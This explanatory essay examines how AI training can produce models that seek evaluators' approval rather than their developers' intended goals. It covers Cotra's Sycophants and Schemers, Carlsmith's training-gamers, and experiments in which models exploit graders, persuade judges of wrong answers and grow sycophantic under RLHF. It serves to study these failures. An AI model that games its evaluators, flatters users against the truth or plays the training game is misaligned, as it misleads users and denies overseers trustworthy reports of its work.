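# AI models that seek evaluators' approval, and how to tell them from models with the intended goal

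## Approval and intended goals in AI training

AI developers train their models largely by judging what the models produce. A person or a program scores each output, and the training procedure makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The method depends on the judgements being right. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind used it to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. People compared pairs of short video clips of the robot's attempts and picked the better one. The robot ended up placing its hand between the camera and the object, so that it "only appeared to be grasping ..." (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*, 2017). The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let people judge depth.

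The developers' intended goal was a firm grip on the object, but their training rewarded clips in which the grip looked firm from one angle. A grip that looks firm usually is firm, but not always. AI models that answer questions and write software have the same problem, since developers who want a model to give true answers in practice reward answers that seem true. The model may learn the intended goal, or it may learn the goal of winning a favourable judgement, whether or not that judgement is correct, which is approval-seeking. The difference matters because an approval-seeking model does good work only to the extent that somebody can check it.

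### How judgement enters training

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is first pretrained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For Claude Opus 5, a model from 2026, Anthropic lists this text as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. The model is a neural network, in effect a very long list of adjustable numbers called weights. After each batch of predictions, stochastic gradient descent adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the predictions better. Nobody's approval plays a part at this stage, because the target is the token that actually came next. The pretrained model can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant.

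Post-training uses people's judgements to turn a pretrained language model into an assistant. The standard method goes back to the project that produced the robot hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognise but cannot easily define with a formula, such as a backflip. They showed a person two clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. For language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead.

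People could not watch everything, since the agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. So the researchers trained a second network to predict the human choices. This is the reward model. It gives each clip a number r, and the gap between two numbers fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Equal numbers give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for slips by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This accounts for careless errors, but not for a rater who misjudges the same camera angle every time, because a consistent mistake looks the same in the data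 as a preference.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, the reward model scores it, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For the backflip, a person supplied about 900 judgements in less than an hour, while the agent built up about 70 hours of experience. The reward model therefore did nearly all of the scoring, much of it on movements that no person had rated. This introduces new errors. DeepMind (2017) reported that when people stopped giving feedback early in training, the reward model overrated unfamiliar situations, and in one game the agent settled into hitting the ball back and forth instead of trying to win the point. The agent was exploiting a weakness in the reward model rather than in human eyesight, as the robot hand had.

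Anthropic still uses crowd workers for what it calls "preference selection", but programs now do much of the judging. In mathematics and coding, a grader can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code against a set of tests. Open-ended work can't be checked this way, so developers often have another language model judge it against a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on medical, legal and financial tasks. Each rubric lists criteria with positive or negative weights, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. For the medical tasks, the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

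Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for urging the patient to seek emergency care, 3 for asking about current medicines, and minus 4 for recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that urges emergency care but also recommends the dangerous dose should get (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. If the judge overlooks the dose, the answer gets 5/8, or 0.625, and training pushes the model towards more answers of that kind. Plesner and colleagues rank an all-knowing "oracle" as the best judge but call it unattainable; human annotators and AI judges only approximate it. The word *evaluator* covers any source of the score, whether a crowd worker, a reward model, a set of tests or an AI judge.

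### The agent that ran past the coin

A model can learn the wrong goal from an evaluator's errors, but it can also learn one from a reward that contains no errors. In CoinRun, a video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a character starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and collects a single coin at the far right. Only the coin brings reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on this game until it played well, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

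"Move right" is a proxy goal. It fits the training perfectly, since the coin was always to the right, but it fails when the coin is somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the *intended objective*, the reward the designers had in mind, from the *behavioural objective*, the reward the agent's behaviour appears to maximise. The behavioural objective might have been to reach the wall at the end of the level, and only further experiments favoured "move right".

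A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the test, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels with randomly placed coins. That score would be misleading on its own, because a baseline agent got the coin in 55.50%. An agent that runs right will bump into many coins on the way, and the small difference could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Which goal an agent learns depends on what is easy for the network to learn, regardless of what its designers intended. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The training data was consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape. When the researchers offered the agent a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape.

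Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result: agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Variety helps because whenever moving right and getting the coin require different actions, the reward favours getting the coin. Approval is harder to correct this way, because when the true answer differs from the one the evaluator likes, the reward goes to the one the evaluator likes.

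### Saints, Sycophants and Schemers

The usual names for the possible outcomes come from *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no adviser, résumés or references, and must choose using an interview or work trial that a child could devise. Some candidates are Saints, who really want to look after the child's long-term interests. Sycophants will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. Schemers want the company's wealth and power for their own purposes and behave well until they have the job. The child can ask everyone for a five-year plan and hire the author of the most convincing one, but can't tell which plans are good.

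In this analogy, the child is the developer and the hiring process is training. A Saint model has exactly the goals its developers wanted. A Sycophant model pursues only human approval. Cotra's example is a financial adviser that gets high approval when its customers make money, and so learns to invest their money in Ponzi schemes, whose returns look excellent for a while. People would presumably notice eventually and rate such advice poorly. Cotra thinks it is unclear whether this would turn the Sycophant into a Saint or only teach it to hide its behavior better. A Schemer model has developed some other goal, such as learning as much physics as possible, and performs well in training so that it can pursue that goal later.

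In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) makes finer distinctions. He uses "training-gamers" for models that understand how their training works and deliberately aim at the process that assigns reward, and compares them to an engineer who works for good performance reviews rather than good widgets. An engineer who simply likes good reviews corresponds to a "reward-on-the-episode seeker", where an episode is roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to care about consequences. A model that games its training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs, is a schemer, a term on which the two vocabularies agree.

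Cotra's Sycophant is the closest match to Carlsmith's reward-on-the-episode seeker, but only a rough one. Reward can come from a program as well as from a person. Carlsmith's seeker also knows it is in training, while a Sycophant could seek the approval of whoever it is interacting with without thinking about training.

Carlsmith also describes two types of model that are not training-gamers. The coin agent is a "misgeneralized non-training-gamer", which follows a proxy goal and doesn't know that a reward process exists. A "training saint" directly pursues what the process rewards, which Carlsmith calls the specified goal. A training saint can be very different from Cotra's Saint, despite the resemblance. If raters reliably reward agreeable answers, then agreeableness is part of what the process rewards, and a training saint could be a flatterer, which Cotra's Saint could not be because the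 developers never wanted flattery.

Carlsmith and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger disagree about whether training specifies human approval itself. In comments that Carlsmith prints, Hubinger treats approval as the object of training, so that a model seeking it is doing exactly what its training specified, and he compares such a model with a schemer. Carlsmith is wary of this and prefers to say that training specifies the things people approve of, such as helpfulness and honesty, which means an approval-seeking model is pursuing something else. Carlsmith admits that the line between the reward process and the thing it rewards blurs quickly. Under either description, the practical problem is the same for anyone who wants true answers.

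### Winning approval and wanting it

All these types differ in their goals, but developers mostly see behaviour. OpenAI wrote that its method can produce agents that "trick the evaluators", which suggests intent, but the robot hand didn't need any intent to do this. Some of the positions it tried looked like grasps, people preferred those clips, and training made the positions more frequent. The network didn't have to represent a camera or a person for this to happen.

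Training favours behaviour that wins approval, whatever the model's goal, and a Saint wins plenty of it. A model with the *goal* of winning approval estimates what the evaluator will like and chooses its outputs on that basis. If it learned that the evaluator's taste had changed, its outputs would change too, whereas a habit would continue until further training altered it. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for instance by agreeing with a mistaken claim, is also a behaviour, so a model can show a lot of it without being a Sycophant in Cotra's sense.

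Carlsmith grants that reinforcement learning does not by itself make reward the model's objective. It makes high-reward actions more likely, but does not settle what objectives, if any, the model forms. Carlsmith still finds goals close to reward a natural guess, since they lead to well-rewarded behaviour. A model with a goal like curiosity will sometimes act in ways that earn less reward, and developers can find those cases and train against them. The optimists whose views Cotra reports doubt that advanced models will have long-term goals at all. They expect models to be more like tools or bundles of habits, and consider the talk of Saints and Schemers too anthropomorphic.

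This objection has some force, but the question is still meaningful. Langosco and colleagues use a much less demanding definition of a goal. They count an agent as goal-directed if its behaviour is more probable assuming that it is maximising some reward than assuming that it is following a fixed, unoptimised set of responses. By that standard the coin agent has a goal, whether or not it wants anything. A language model could be approval-seeking in the same sense. It could also be so only in part, since, as Carlsmith notes, a real model may well have a mix of these motivations.

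Approval also has to be somebody's, and the candidates can disagree:

- **The user** in the conversation may like hearing a mistaken belief confirmed.
- **A typical rater**, of the kind the developer pays to compare answers, may prefer a confident tone whatever this particular user thinks.
- **The grader** passes any output that meets its checks, including code that satisfies the tests and does not work.
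- **The developer** knows best what the intended goal was, but can misjudge whether an output achieves it.

If a user insists that a false claim is true, a model that seeks the user's approval will agree, but one that seeks the approval of a grader that has the correct answer will politely correct the user. On that question, the second model will look just like a model with the intended goal.

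## Why only evaluators' mistakes separate the two goals

The two goals lead to the same behaviour wherever the evaluator judges correctly, and well-chosen evaluators judge correctly most of the time. A little notation shows when the two models can behave differently.

### The formal condition

Let s be a situation, such as a question, and let a be an output that the model could give. I(s,a) is the intended value of the output, meaning how good it is by the standard the developers had in mind. J(s,a) is the approval the evaluator would give it. A model with the intended goal picks the output with the highest I, and an approval-seeker picks the output with the highest J. In a separating case, these are different outputs:

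argmax_a I(s,a) ≠ argmax_a J(s,a)

In every other situation the two models do the same thing. Bayes' rule gives the value of watching them do it:

P(intended | a) / P(approval | a) = P(intended) / P(approval) × P(a | intended) / P(a | approval)

The last fraction compares how likely the output is under each goal. When both goals call for the same output, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who starts at even odds will still be at even odds after watching a model answer a million such questions perfectly. Now suppose that in a separating case, an honest model gives the true answer 95% of the time and an approval-seeker gives it 5% of the time. A single true answer then multiplies the odds in favour of honesty by 19.

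The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that if two reward functions lead to the same expert behaviour, "no amount of expert demonstrations can distinguish them". They add that this ambiguity is harmless if every candidate reward function gives the same result in the intended application. Similarly, if people only asked a model questions that its evaluators could mark correctly, it would not matter which goal the model had.

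Some mistakes don't create a separating case, because the correct answer still gets the highest score. Suppose an evaluator asks for the capital of Australia and gives full marks for Canberra, half marks for Sydney and none for Melbourne. The half marks are a mistake, but both models will answer Canberra. Similarly, an evaluator who adds ten points to every answer gets every score wrong without changing which answer comes top. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains the general result that two reward functions share the same full set of optimal choices if and only if they differ by an "optimality-preserving transformation", a change that leaves the best actions best.

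Language models usually sample their outputs instead of always giving the best one, so evaluators' mistakes about lower-ranked outputs could slightly affect what a model says. If the approval-seeker gives each output with probability proportional to exp(βJ), where β is a fixed number, it will say Sydney slightly more often than an honest model that follows the same rule with I in place of J. But to detect this, a tester would need a huge number of samples and would have to know precisely how an honest model makes mistakes.

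Pass-or-fail graders can also produce ties between good and bad work. If a set of tests passes both a working program and a broken one, an approval-seeker could write either. If a model writes the broken program when it could have written the working one, that is evidence against its having the intended goal. Writing the working program is only weak evidence that it has that goal.

### A thousand questions

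Suppose developers train two models on 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. The evaluators are wrong about 30 of the questions. Both models know every correct answer, and the approval-seeker also knows what the evaluators believe.

| | 970 questions the evaluators get right | 30 questions they get wrong | Actually correct | Marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | True answer | True answer | 100% | 97% |
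| Approval-seeker | True answer | False answer | 97% | 100% |

Any test that the evaluators mark will favour the wrong model. A longer test makes the problem worse. With 100,000 questions and the same error rate, the honest model would still be three points behind, and the developers would be more confident in the wrong conclusion.

A perfect answer key reverses the ranking, but the two models' scores still differ only because of the 30 questions that the evaluators got wrong. A tester who has such a key and checks 20 questions at random has a 54% chance of picking none of those 30 and seeing no difference between the models. If developers knew that their evaluators were wrong 3% of the time, they would have reason to distrust a score of 100%, because no truthful model could get it. But to learn that error rate, they would need someone who knew the correct answers.

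### What a usable case needs

The example assumes a good deal about what everyone knows. In practice, a case can only reveal a model's goal if four things are true at once:

1. The evaluator errs, and the error puts a wrong output on top.
2. The model knows the truth.
3. The model can predict the error.
4. The tester knows the truth.

If the evaluator makes no mistake, both goals lead to the same output. An honest model that doesn't know the truth may also give the evaluator's wrong answer, perhaps because it learned the same myth from the same websites. An approval-seeking model that can't predict the mistake will usually do best by telling the truth, so it will look honest. A tester who shares the evaluator's mistake will mark the approval-seeking model right and the honest model wrong.

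A wrong answer that pleases the evaluator is evidence of approval-seeking only if the model could have given a better one. The tester therefore has to find out separately what the model knows, for instance by asking the same question in a setting where nobody seems to favour either answer.

### Random and systematic errors

Whether a model can predict an error depends largely on whether the error is random or systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference for graders that mark outputs right or wrong. A random error, such as a slip of the mouse, may depend on whether the output is correct, but on nothing else about the question or the output. A systematic error is a function of the question and the output. A grader that passes any answer containing a certain word makes systematic errors, and so does a rater who believes a popular myth.

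Suppose a grader passes wrong answers at rate p and fails right answers at rate q, in both cases at random. A wrong answer can expect a mark of p and a right answer a mark of 1 − q, so the right answer is ahead by

1 − p − q

If p is 20% and q is 10%, a false answer has an expected mark of 0.2 and a true answer 0.9. The true answer has the higher expected mark as long as p and q add up to less than 100%, so a model that wants high marks should give it. If the 30 mistakes in the example were slips of this kind, the approval-seeker would answer all 1,000 questions truthfully and expect to score 97%, the same as the honest model, so no test on those questions could tell the two apart.

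In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) derive the same expression and find that training mostly behaves as it predicts. They discuss an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which the grader reversed its marks on 40% of the mathematics questions. The model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a standard test, compared with 75.85% when the marks were correct. When the grader reversed its marks on 50% of the questions, which makes the expression zero, the model learned nothing. The grader always preferred wrong answers on the reversed questions, but nothing in a question showed whether its marks were reversed. The expression is incomplete, however, because a different model collapsed when the grader reversed only 30% of the marks.

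Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds of error. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted mistakes in the grader. One model reached 85.6% with a correct grader, 82.2% with a grader that passed half of all wrong answers at random, and 0.6% with a grader that passed anything containing the word "python". The last score was so low because the model learned to write something that looked like Python code and make up the result. When the "python" rule worked only half the time, the model stopped exploiting it. This fits the arithmetic above, since a wrong answer containing "python" then earned half a mark on average, less than the full mark for a right answer.

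An evaluator's error rate is a poor guide to the number of separating cases. In their most extreme test, Egashira and colleagues used a grader that failed every answer written in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. One model switched to Chinese and kept getting better at sums. Another inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. If the developers wanted only correct sums, there were no separating cases, even though the grader's error rate started close to 100%, but if they also wanted readable English, almost every question was one.

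Human raters make both kinds of error too, and collecting more ratings averages out only the random ones.

### Persuasive outputs create new cases

The example also treats the evaluators' 30 mistakes as a fixed list, which is reasonable when the only possible answers are yes and no. But most models can write any text, and J depends on the output as well as the question. An evaluator who would reject a wrong answer on its own may accept it at the end of a well-written explanation.

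The formal condition compares the best outputs the model can produce. A more capable model can produce more outputs, and some of the new ones may be wrong but very convincing. A question on which the evaluator used to be perfectly reliable can therefore become a separating case, even though neither the question nor the evaluator has changed.

Wang tested something close to this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), training small models on school mathematics problems with another language model as the judge. The judge saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer, and Wang kept it unchanged throughout. In one pairing of model and judge, the judge's acceptance rate on 200 new problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a larger judge from the same family, the acceptance rate rose less, from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed at 33%.

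In one of the accepted answers, the model correctly works out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then adds these up to 31 instead of 41. The judge made a mistake and the tester had the answer key, but the case still isn't much use for finding out the model's goal. A model this small may have just added wrongly, and the judge would probably have accepted 41 too. Wang's results are better evidence about the evaluator, whose mistakes became much more common once a model had trained against it.

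Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern for a grader that also worked without an answer key. It caught 68% of the wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. They note that almost all published error rates come from a fixed set of outputs, and that those rates may be too low for a model that is still improving. A tester who collects separating cases from an older model's outputs will therefore miss the ones that a newer model creates. The new cases are also harder to recognise, because whatever persuaded the evaluator may also persuade the tester.

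### Honesty can at best tie

Evaluators' systematic errors affect which model results from training, as well as which tests can identify it. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra imagines a company training a model called Alex with human feedback on a wide range of tasks. Alex understands how its training works and what its evaluators are like. Cotra argues that training would push Alex towards "playing the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to the researchers and knowingly ignoring their intentions wherever that gets more reward.

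Cotra asks the reader to imagine the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, or worked out natural selection or the Big Bang, it would probably get more reward for lying about this, or at least softening it, than for telling the truth plainly. Cotra would be very surprised if present-day engineers had no comparable errors. People also tend to like quick fixes and underrate rare disasters, so Alex could gain approval in subtler ways, such as by making a supply chain more efficient from day to day but more fragile in a crisis.

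The core of the argument takes one line in the notation above. Let h(s) be the output that an honest model gives in situation s. Over all the situations in training,

Σ max_a J(s,a) ≥ Σ J(s, h(s))

The left side is the approval-seeker's total and the right side is the honest model's. Since nothing can score higher than the maximum, the honest model's total can never be larger. The totals are equal only if training contains no situation in which the model could realise that dishonesty would get more reward. Even then, as Cotra notes, equal reward is no reason to expect the honest strategy rather than the other.

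This is close to a tautology, and it doesn't establish how large the gap is. Better evaluators might not close it. In the essay's *Appendices*, Cotra considers a series of them, in which Alex talks to third-graders while sixth-graders judge its honesty, then talks to sixth-graders while ninth-graders judge, and so on. Alex might learn that someone better informed is always watching, but the series has to end, and Alex could always act as if the best-informed evaluators were judging it. If the Church used only its brightest scholars as evaluators, Alex would still do better by agreeing with them about the Sun.

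Another proposal is to use many different kinds of evaluators, so that their biases cancel out. Cotra grants that this could help somewhat. If Alex can't tell whether a Democrat or a Republican will mark its answer, it can't tailor the answer to either, and a systematic error starts to behave like a random one. The proposal fails if Alex can guess from context who is judging, or if all the evaluators share a weakness, such as Cotra's example of susceptibility to flattery.

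### Might training prefer honesty anyway?

Reward is not the only influence on what a network learns, as the maze agent's preference for colour over shape showed. Perhaps honesty is easier to learn than approval-seeking, as colour was easier than shape. A truthful model needs to know the facts and report them, while an approval-seeker needs to know the facts, keep track of what its evaluators believe, and report their beliefs where these differ from the facts.

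*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this hope. If feedback is nearly right, the simplest rule that fits it may be the intended behaviour, with the evaluators' mistakes left over as noise. Neural networks do tend to learn simpler functions first. The paper also cites an experiment in which Burns and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on weaker models' answers. The strong models corrected some of the weaker models' mistakes without being given the correct answers.

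The students did not correct all of the errors, and Harris and colleagues suggest that systematic errors are the ones likely to remain. If the evaluators' mistakes on the 30 questions have nothing in common, a network has to memorise each one, and honesty is a much simpler rule. But if the evaluators side with whatever the person asking seems to believe in all 30, the simple rule "agree with the person" fits every mistake. Harris and colleagues give this behaviour, sycophancy, as the typical example of a simple rule that fits flawed feedback well.

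Cotra accepts that the simplicity of honesty could make a model honest if honesty earned almost as much reward as deception, though even that is "far from certain". But Cotra argues that the gap in reward will be significant, because people have large blind spots. Humans find lying difficult too, but they manage it when they gain enough from it, as undercover agents do. Expecting honesty despite the gap also assumes that gradient descent is good enough to produce an extremely capable model, yet keeps missing a strategy that reliably gets more reward. Cotra expects gradient descent to fall short in many strange ways, but not in the ways "most convenient to us".

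The three-point gap in the example is an average, so simplicity may not overcome it as easily as its size suggests. The whole gap comes from 30 questions on which the honest answer fails and the false one passes, and training penalises honesty whenever one of them comes up. The other 970 questions don't offset this, because both models get full marks on them. This favours Cotra's side of the argument, at least where the mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn. But the model won't necessarily seek approval on every subject, because evaluators' mistakes cluster in certain ones. It could learn to be truthful about arithmetic but accommodating about politics.

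Another objection is that a model might learn honesty early in training and keep it. Children learn not to steal at an age when adults easily catch them, and most grow up with an aversion to theft that holds even when they could get away with it. Cotra doubts that the analogy works. A model might instead become attached to something else that went with high ratings early on, such as curiosity. It is also not much like an impressionable child, because it begins this stage of training having already read a great deal, possibly including papers about reward.

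Cotra describes the kind of experiment that would be persuasive. Researchers would first show that a model has some ability, such as recognising the colour red, and then reward it for using that ability, say by approaching red objects. In many different domains, they would have to correctly predict the specific thing the model would do instead, such as approaching purple objects. The yellow gem experiment doesn't meet this standard, because colour and shape earned the same reward in training. It shows that networks favour one goal over another when both are equally rewarded. Those who expect honesty to win need to show a network that keeps to the less rewarded goal when it is able to pursue the more rewarded one.

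## How training rewards evaluators' mistakes

Cotra predicts that, with real raters and training methods, approval-seeking will earn noticeably more reward than honesty. For this to happen, raters must prefer flawed answers in some consistent way, the reward model must learn that preference, and the model in training must find outputs that exploit it. Any of these steps could fail. Raters' mistakes might cancel out, or the reward model might miss a faint pattern in their choices. Researchers have measured what happens at each step, mostly in small or older models. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to ChatGPT after a similar problem appeared.

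### Raters who prefer a convincing falsehood

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, started from comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. Then they fitted a formula that predicts which answer the rater chose:

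P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the two are equal. Each α is a fitted weight, and σ turns the total into a probability. The formula predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater chose, but the effect was small. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chances of being chosen by more than about 6%. Agreeable answers could also have been better in some way that the 23 features didn't measure.

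A more direct test used 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, Sharma and colleagues produced a truthful answer explaining the error and a persuasive answer endorsing it, which was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Five crowd workers compared each pair without internet access. They mostly preferred the truth, but on the hardest misconceptions the average worker chose the falsehood more than 35% of the time. A majority vote improved the judgements but did not make them reliable. The workers were judging answers written for someone else and had stated no opinion that the answers could flatter, so many who chose a falsehood were probably just persuaded by it.

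In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that ratings will favour agreement more strongly when the raters wrote the question themselves, because a person with a misconception tends to prefer the answer that shares it. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They have not tested this, but it matters for any developer who trains on users' own ratings.

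Asking raters to explain their choices may not expose their mistakes, because people can justify a choice they didn't make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked an answer connecting Lucifer's name with the planet Venus. The page instead showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

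This means that a plausible explanation is poor evidence that the rater had a stable reason. It does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, since an ordinary labelling task records the first choice and swaps nothing. Another result is more worrying for the labels themselves: Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels on the same kind of data only 56.1% of the time, when coin tosses would have given 50%.

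AI judges have a different weakness. They often abandon their choices when someone argues with them. When Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected, nine of them almost always corrected this false claim. But when Wu described their choices correctly and then pushed back, the thirteen models with usable results gave way in a median of 91.4% of trials. Nobody argues with a judge during ordinary training, so this matters most if the pushback can come from the output being scored.

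### What the reward model learns

The reward model has to generalize from these choices. Sharma and colleagues gave the 266 misconceptions to the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", 95% of the time. Some of this preference is probably reasonable, because bare corrections are unhelpful. The model usually scored a correction that explained the error above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

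When Sharma and colleagues added a user's request for truthful answers to the reward model's input, the model selected less sycophantic answers. It evidently had some information about which answers were truthful but gave that information too little weight in its ordinary scores. More data of the same kind would not necessarily fix this, because the weighting came from the raters' choices.

Reward models can also exaggerate what raters like. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or flattery. They compared reward models' choices with people's majority votes on 100 pairs of answers per feature. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but moderately positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36).

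Part of the cause was in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer had list formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A rater may choose an answer with jargon because an expert-sounding answer is often more accurate, and a reward model trained on that choice may learn to reward the jargon.

Flattery was an exception, since the reward models favoured it about as often as people did. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as judges for Bharadwaj and colleagues, the models preferred the flattering answer around 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. This weakens one suggestion from Shapira and colleagues, to avoid raters' biases by using AI feedback instead. Retraining the reward models on corrected examples reduced their average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, but increased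 their disagreement on flattery from 40.6% to 44.4%. Flattery in this experiment means phrases such as "your insightful question", which can appear in an accurate answer, so rewarding it produces false answers only when the truth is unflattering.

Developers usually check a reward model by counting how often it agrees with raters on new comparisons, but this count is surprisingly insensitive to wrong labels. When Wu swapped a random 10% of the labels in a training set, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy measures which answer scores higher, not by how much. The average margin between the two scores halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for a small model, and when 32.6% were wrong for a larger one. Swapping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal, and AI judges were most likely to accept a choice they hadn't made on close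 pairs.

Because these swaps are random, they should not teach the reward model any particular wrong preference, but they can leave room for systematic errors in the reward. Wu found that with half the labels swapped, which leaves no information in them, the reward model still tended to score longer answers higher. When Wu used this reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, its picks were no better than random, although the scores it gave them rose steadily with the number of candidates.

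### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

A 6% advantage for agreeable answers may not sound like much. Shapira and colleagues show how training can turn a small preference into a strong tendency. In the idealised version of the standard method, the trained model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

π_β(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × exp(β r(x,y)) / Z

Here π_base is the probability before this training, r is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how hard training pushes towards high reward and away from the original model.

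Suppose a user holds a false belief, and 60% of the time raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. A reward model that fits those choices will score the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.405β), or 1.5 to the power of β, where β is how strongly training favors higher-scoring answers. If the model originally agreed 20% of the time, it will agree 27% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10, even though the raters' preference stays at 60%.

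Training amplifies good judgement in the same way. If raters prefer the correction 60% of the time, the model agrees with the false belief only 3% of the time at β = 5. Whether training makes the model more or less truthful on a given prompt depends on whether raters prefer the correction more than half the time, so a reward model that is right on average can still make a model less truthful on particular subjects.

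Real answers vary in quality, so the general result is about a covariance. The change in how often the model agrees is

Cov(agreement, exp(βr)) / Z

computed over answers from the original model. When training is weak, agreement rises if agreeing answers get more reward on average than correcting ones. When training is strong, exp(βr) is dominated by the few answers with the highest reward. A handful of brilliant defences of a false belief can then outweigh many feeble ones, even if corrections get more reward on average. The change also depends on how often the original model did each thing. A model that never agrees with a false belief gives training nothing to amplify.

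Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is by taking questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer and generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of N replies produced more sycophancy on those prompts as N grew, and less on the rest.

This split may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects. As Claude 2's reinforcement learning progressed, it increasingly tailored its feedback on a text to whether the user liked the text, and it more often repeated users' mistakes, such as attributing a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath. But there was little change in how often it gave a wrong answer because the user had suggested it. When Sharma and colleagues instead used the reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers,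 both repeated mistakes and wrong answers suggested by users became less common. They point out that agreement is only one of several things the reward model rewards, so optimising for its score need not increase every form of sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer,

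λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) over agreeing and correcting answers. If the ratio is below 1, no penalty is necessary. In the 60–40 example, λ comes to 0.405, which exactly cancels the raters' bias. They have not tried this in training. The harder problem is that the penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so somebody has to know which users are wrong. Developers can use it against known misconceptions, but it does nothing about a mistake that the developers share.

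### More approval without more correct answers

A reward model's mistakes would be less serious if people could spot the flaws in the resulting outputs. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether they can in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using 150 hours of human evaluation. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

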